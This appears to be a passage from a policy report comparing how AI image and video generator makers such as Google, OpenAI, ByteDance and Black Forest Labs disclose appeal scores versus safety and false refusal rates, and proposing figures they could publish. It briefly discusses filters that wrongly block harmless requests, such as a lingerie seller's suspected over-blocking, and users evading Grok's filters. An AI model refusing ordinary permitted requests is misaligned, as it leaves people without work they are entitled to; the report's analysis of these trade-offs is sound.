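California's AI Transparency Act took effect the same month. Ahmed explains that it requires companies to provide provenance data for the images they generate and to offer free public detection tools. As passed in 2024, it also requires large providers to offer a visible mark, but lets the customer decide whether to use it. OpenAI's current system works in much the same way.

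Neither law helps much if nobody reads the labels. Many people ask chatbots whether a picture is real, but *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots weren't looking for the labels that California requires. In the Brennan Center's tests, most failed to recognise even fakes they had made themselves. *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025) had reported the same failure. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact recorded 39 major errors by chatbots in five months. In one case, most of the models it asked said that an AI-generated picture of a damaged aeroplane window was real.

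Social networks are better placed to check, since they can scan every upload automatically. Meta says it uses C2PA and other signals to label AI-generated material that it detects. Starting in January 2027, a 2025 amendment to California's act will require large platforms to show users the provenance data that the platforms find.

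## What do companies disclose, and what do they leave out?

The companies that publish the most about their generators tend to cover either the appeal of the outputs or their safety. OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 give unsafe output rates but don't mention preference rewards. ByteDance describes its reward models in detail, but none of the rewards it names concerns safety. Three Google image cards published between November 2025 and June 2026 contain 270 Elo scores and no violation rates.

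### Seven companies compared

The first table covers training and appeal. Its last column gives Elo scores for general text-to-image requests, from a comparison Google ran and published in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026). The table includes the photo agency Getty Images because Getty sells a generator trained only on pictures it owns or licenses. "Not found" means the item is missing from the company's documents on the product, and a dash means the question is unresolved.

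| Company and product | Reward dimensions named | Weights given | Safety in the reward | Elo in Google's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Images | None in the 2.0 and 2.5 cards | None in the cards | Safety training described, reward not | 1122 (GPT Image 2, low setting) |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Not found | Not found | Possibly | 1080 |
| ByteDance, Seedream and Seedance | Prompt match, text, aesthetics, structure, motion, sound | — | Not among the named rewards | 933 (Seedream 5.0 Lite) |
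| Black Forest Labs, FLUX.2 | Not found | Not found | Not found | 908 (Pro) |
| xAI, Grok Imagine | — | — | — | 970 (Image Pro) |
| Midjourney | — | — | — | Not tested |
| Getty Images | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not tested |

The second table covers safety. Its last column lists cases where a company commented, publicly or to a regulator, on something that had gone wrong.

| Company | Unsafe output rate | False refusal rate | Outside tests | Company's account of an incident |
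|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.09% and 1.41% for the two versions of Images 2.5 | None in the 2.0 and 2.5 cards | Brennan Center, NewsGuard | Martin Luther King videos, 2025 |
| Google | Not found | Not found | Brennan Center, NewsGuard, Dai and colleagues | Gemini's pictures of people, 2024 |
| ByteDance | — | — | — | Promise of stronger safeguards, 2026 |
| Black Forest Labs | Only relative to other models | Not found | Cinder, which the company hired | Not found |
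| xAI | "Roughly halved" on X, starting level unknown | — | AI Forensics, Common Sense Media | Replies to Canada's privacy commissioner, 2026 |
| Midjourney | — | — | NewsGuard, 2024 | — |
| Getty Images | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The Elo scores come from Google, a competitor of OpenAI, which chose the prompts and settings. Google had little reason to favor OpenAI, but it still ranked OpenAI's model first, 42 points ahead of its own Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. That lead corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons.

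Getty Images (2026) is unusually frank about its filters. The company warns in its model card that they can block safe prompts and pictures and can miss unsafe ones, but it doesn't say how often. It covers customers' legal costs up to a limit that depends on the package they buy. That coverage may be more useful than an error rate to a business worried about copyright claims, but it doesn't help a customer when the filters block a harmless request.

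### Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) is the February model card for the generator better known as Nano Banana 2. The Elo scores it reports again come from Google's own human evaluations. The highest-scoring setting lets the model reason and search for text and images before generating an image.

| Model | Overall preference | Visual quality |
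|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, best setting | 1079 | 1140 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1047 | 975 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 1021 | 1043 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 928 | 759 |
| Grok Imagine Image Pro | 906 | 953 |

The visual quality and overall preference columns measure different things. The scores imply that Google's model would beat GPT Image 1.5 in about 72% of comparisons on visual quality but only 55% on overall preference. Seedream 5.0 Lite is nearly 200 points behind Grok in visual quality, yet people preferred Seedream overall.

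Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) defines overall preference as how well a picture fulfils the user's intent, so a plain picture can rank above a more beautiful one that fits that intent less well.

In the safety section of the February card, Google names six kinds of harmful content that its policies aim to prevent, including hate speech and sexually explicit material. It also lists automated and human evaluations during development, red teaming (attempts by specialists to provoke violations), checks by staff outside the development team, and a review before release. It doesn't give the results of any of these tests for the image model.

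For further safety details, Google refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, the language model the image generator is built on. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports changes from the previous model, such as −3.1% for text safety and −10.4% for unjustified refusals, but these tests concern text answers. The changes are also hard to interpret without a starting level. If −10.4% is a relative fall, for example, unjustified refusals might have dropped from 20% to 17.9%, or from 2% to 1.8%.

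In the image card, Google DeepMind lists "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" among the steps that reduce risk. A critic is presumably a model that judges outputs. The phrase most naturally means that Google rewards its generator partly for following policy, which would make it one of the few companies to say so. But it might also refer to the training of the underlying language model. Google doesn't say what the humans and critics judge, or how much weight safety gets relative to appeal.

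The same list appears word for word in the June card and in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025). Readers can't tell whether Google trained the three models in the same way or reused the text.

### Google's other image and video cards

Google DeepMind's *Veo 2 Model Card* reports "low violation rates" across the company's content policies with filters switched on, so Google has clearly measured them. For Imagen 4, Google tested for violence, hate, explicit sexualisation and "over-sexualization". The last category is the most useful for finding out whether preference tuning makes pictures more revealing than the prompt requires, but Google reported only that Imagen 4 did about as well as Imagen 3 or better.

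Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026) is the clearest example of a company disclosing more detail about win rates than about safety. It reports the video model's win rates against Veo 3.1 Fast to a tenth of a percentage point, along with the number of prompts, but includes only one sentence on safety results.

| Generator | Card | Published results on appeal | Published results on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
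| Imagen 4 | May 2025 | Elo chart | "Similar to or better than" Imagen 3 |
| Veo 3 | May 2025 | Best overall preference against rivals | Violations found, specific ones fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | November 2025 | 78 Elo scores | None for pictures |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | February 2026 | 62 Elo scores | None for pictures |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | April 2026 | Won 54.6% from text, 47.2% from pictures | No regression seen |
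| Gemini Omni Flash | May 2026 | Postponed | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image | June 2026 | 130 Elo scores | None for pictures |

Google gives the number of prompts behind Veo 3.1 Lite's win rates, so readers can estimate the margins of error. With one vote per prompt, a 54.6% win rate over 1,000 comparisons has a margin of about three points, so the lead is probably real. The 47.2% win rate for animating pictures, over 646 comparisons, has a margin of nearly four points, so the two models may be equally good at that task.

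Readers can't judge how reliable Google's "no regression" safety result is, because Google doesn't say how many prompts it tested. A small test could easily miss a real rise in violations.

The Veo 3 card discloses more about bias than about violations. Google DeepMind reports that the model tended to show people with lighter skin when the prompt didn't mention race. This warning is useful to customers, but the company doesn't give a rate here either.

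When Google launched Gemini Omni Flash in May, Google DeepMind promised to publish quality results once developers and businesses could use the model. It made no such promise about safety results. On the product page, Google DeepMind now advertises "exceptional results" in editing and generation, and lists the kinds of safety evaluation it ran but not the results.

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists newer cards for Nano Banana 2.1, dated 6 October 2026, and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, dated 5 November, so Google's practice may have changed after June.

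Google has promised more disclosure than these cards provide. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it committed to publish its models' capabilities and limitations and to be transparent about its risk assessments and their outcomes, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune was reporting that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, without a card. Google has been quicker to publish cards for image generators, and the one for Gemini 3 Pro Image came out in the same month as the model. Whether the Seoul promise covers image generators is debatable. If it does, a list of test types doesn't fulfil it, because Google also promised to be transparent about outcomes.

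### Why outsiders can't plot quality against safety

A before-and-after test of one generator would show what a safeguard costs if it measured appeal as well as violations. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Version of one generator | Comparisons won against the first version | Unsafe output rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 50% (by definition) | 1.0% |
| After preference tuning | 70% | 1.6% |
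| After further safety training | 68% | 0.7% |

Here preference tuning made the pictures much more popular and somewhat less safe. Safety training then made them safer than they had been before preference tuning, while popularity fell by only two points. With other numbers, the same training might not look worthwhile. Plotting the popularity and safety of all three versions would show whether it was.

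Google's safety figures are missing. OpenAI comes closest to having both a preference score and a safety figure, because Google's June test gave GPT Image 2 a preference score of 1122 and OpenAI's own card reports an unsafe output rate of 0.87% for Images 2.0. Plotting the two together would still be misleading, because Google labels its entry as the low setting of OpenAI's developer interface, while OpenAI tested ChatGPT, which may have stricter safeguards, as it seemed to with DALL·E 3.

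Even a matched pair of figures would show only OpenAI's final result, not how much appeal the company gave up to reach it.

Adding other companies' figures doesn't produce a curve, because each company measures violations with its own prompts and policy. Elo scores are also hard to compare, because they depend on which rivals a model is tested against. Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 1094 for general text-to-image requests in November 2025 and 1018 in June 2026. The model probably didn't get worse, since Google had replaced several of the rivals with stronger ones.

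Google also doesn't explain in its image cards whether a blocked request counts as a loss or is dropped from the test. If blocked requests are dropped, a company can make its filters much stricter without lowering its Elo score. But suppose they count as losses, and a generator wins 60% of comparisons when both products return a picture, a lead of 70 Elo points. If it blocks 5% of the prompts, it wins 57% and its lead falls to 49 points. If it blocks 21%, as Nano Banana 2 did with Dai and colleagues' stereotype prompts, it loses more often than it wins.

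Third-party leaderboards provide some of the information that companies leave out. Nano Banana 2 came first for text-to-image on Arena and second on Artificial Analysis's ranking, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*. Outsiders can also buy access and send hostile prompts, as NewsGuard did with Nano Banana Pro. But they see only the images that pass every safety check. When a request fails, they usually can't tell whether the generator made a forbidden image or a filter wrongly blocked a harmless one.

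Open weights are the exception, because anyone who downloads FLUX.2 can run the same copy on ordinary and hostile prompts, have people judge the pictures, and plot both results. They would still lack the version from before preference tuning. FLUX 3 Image Klein comes with a base version that might serve as a rough substitute, though it may differ from the finished model in ways other than preference tuning.

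Having the weights also doesn't reveal how the company made them. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* (2026) found no training code, scientific paper or list of data sources for FLUX.2 [dev].

### What the law has added

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form. Black Forest Labs' summary for FLUX 3, *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), last updated on 1 August 2026, lists more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video. Those are the top categories on the form, so it doesn't distinguish 1.1 billion images from 20 billion. For text, the company ticked a range from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

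Black Forest Labs discloses that it trained FLUX 3 on prompts and images from its developer interface, unless customers opted out, and on pictures made by older FLUX models, partly for safety research. It says it didn't use web crawlers, but it doesn't name the private datasets it acquired from other companies.

One question on the form comes close to covering preference data. It covers any remaining sources, and its examples include datasets that people labelled for the company and human data for reinforcement learning. Black Forest Labs answered "No", but elsewhere on the form it mentions human labelling of images and videos.

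California requires developers to describe their training data. In its *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), Black Forest Labs states that its datasets "support reinforcement learning" and help to develop and test safety measures. The company also lists data from labelling services and paid contractors.

The two documents may be consistent. The EU question covers only sources that don't fit the earlier categories, and Black Forest Labs may have counted its labelled data under one of those. The California statement dates from June, before FLUX 3, and covers the whole FLUX family. The reinforcement learning might also use an automatic score instead of human choices. Together, the documents show that the company uses reinforcement learning for some purpose, but not what the reward measures, whether it includes safety, or which models it was used to train.

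This isn't really the company's fault, because both documents cover data, and a preference reward is a training objective. A company could list every picture in its dataset without revealing whether training favoured beauty or modesty. The EU form also explicitly makes allowances for trade secrets in its question about how a company removes illegal content. Black Forest Labs answered that question with one general sentence about filtering and a link to its policy.

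### Does secrecy protect companies and the public?

Companies have a commercial reason to keep annotation guides, reward weights and training objectives secret. These take time and money to develop, and rivals could copy them. That reason is weaker for a plain list of reward dimensions, since any competitor could guess that people want pictures to match the prompt and look good. ByteDance published its dimensions, the size of its reward models and much of its procedure, and Seedance 2.0 still topped the Arena video leaderboard.

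The argument that disclosure helps rivals hardly applies to error rates. A rival that learns that OpenAI's filters let through 1.09% of hostile prompts doesn't learn how to build those filters. OpenAI published such a rate for Images 2.0 in April, and its model led Google's comparison in June. Disclosure may still have hurt OpenAI's competitive position, but evidently not enough to keep its model out of first place.

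Embarrassment may be a stronger motive. A company that publishes an unsafe output rate of 1% can look worse than one that publishes nothing, even if the other company's rate is 10%. The published rate can also rise because the test changed, as apparently happened to Images 2.0 between OpenAI's two cards. No company gains much by publishing first, which is a good argument for requiring every company to publish its rate, with the test conditions next to it.

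The other defence of secrecy is that details help people evade the filters, which is clearly true of some details. A list of blocked names shows which spellings to avoid, and a collection of successful attacks shows how to repeat them. Thresholds and raw classifier scores are also dangerous, because an attacker can use them to adjust a picture little by little until it passes.

An overall failure rate helps attackers much less than a very fine breakdown. Someone who wants a sexual deepfake won't switch to forging receipts just because the filters for wrongdoing are weaker. People also learn to evade filters quickly without the company's help, as Grok's users did. But if a company found that its filters missed a third of violations in one language, announcing this immediately would show attackers which language to use. The company could fix the fault first, then publish the old and new rates.

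Publishing a number also tempts companies to improve the number instead of the product. If the test prompts are public, a company can tune its filters to them and leave other prompts uncovered. Keeping the prompts private prevents this but makes it easier for a company to choose an easy set. An outside tester could hold the prompts and publish only a description of them, such as the share on each subject and the share from real attackers.

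### Figures that would reveal no methods

A company could publish the following for each major release without giving away its recipe or its filters:

- The unsafe output rate on hostile prompts, with the number of prompts and failures, and the generator's violation rate with the filters off. OpenAI already published these for Images 2.0.
- The share of ordinary requests that lead to a violating or needlessly sexual picture.
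- The false refusal rate for the same version, split by broad subject.
- The preference score calculated twice, once without blocked requests and once with each block counted as a loss.
- The violation rate and preference score from just before preference tuning.
- A yes or no on whether the reward covers content policy and, if so, whether it treats a violation as a strict limit or as a penalty that good looks can outweigh.

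The lingerie seller who started the thread *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro* could only suspect that Google had tightened a filter. If suppliers had published the false refusal rate for each version, and updated it whenever their filters changed substantially, the seller could have checked, and could have compared suppliers before building a business on one of them.

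The last item is the closest to a trade secret, but publishing it would not reveal any weights or wording from the annotation guide. It would also show what Google means by reinforcement learning as a safety measure.

Even a large test would be affordable. *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* lists a developer price of $0.067 for a standard picture from Nano Banana 2, so 10,000 pictures would cost $670. Paying people to judge them would cost more, but Google already pays for human comparisons across more than a dozen categories.
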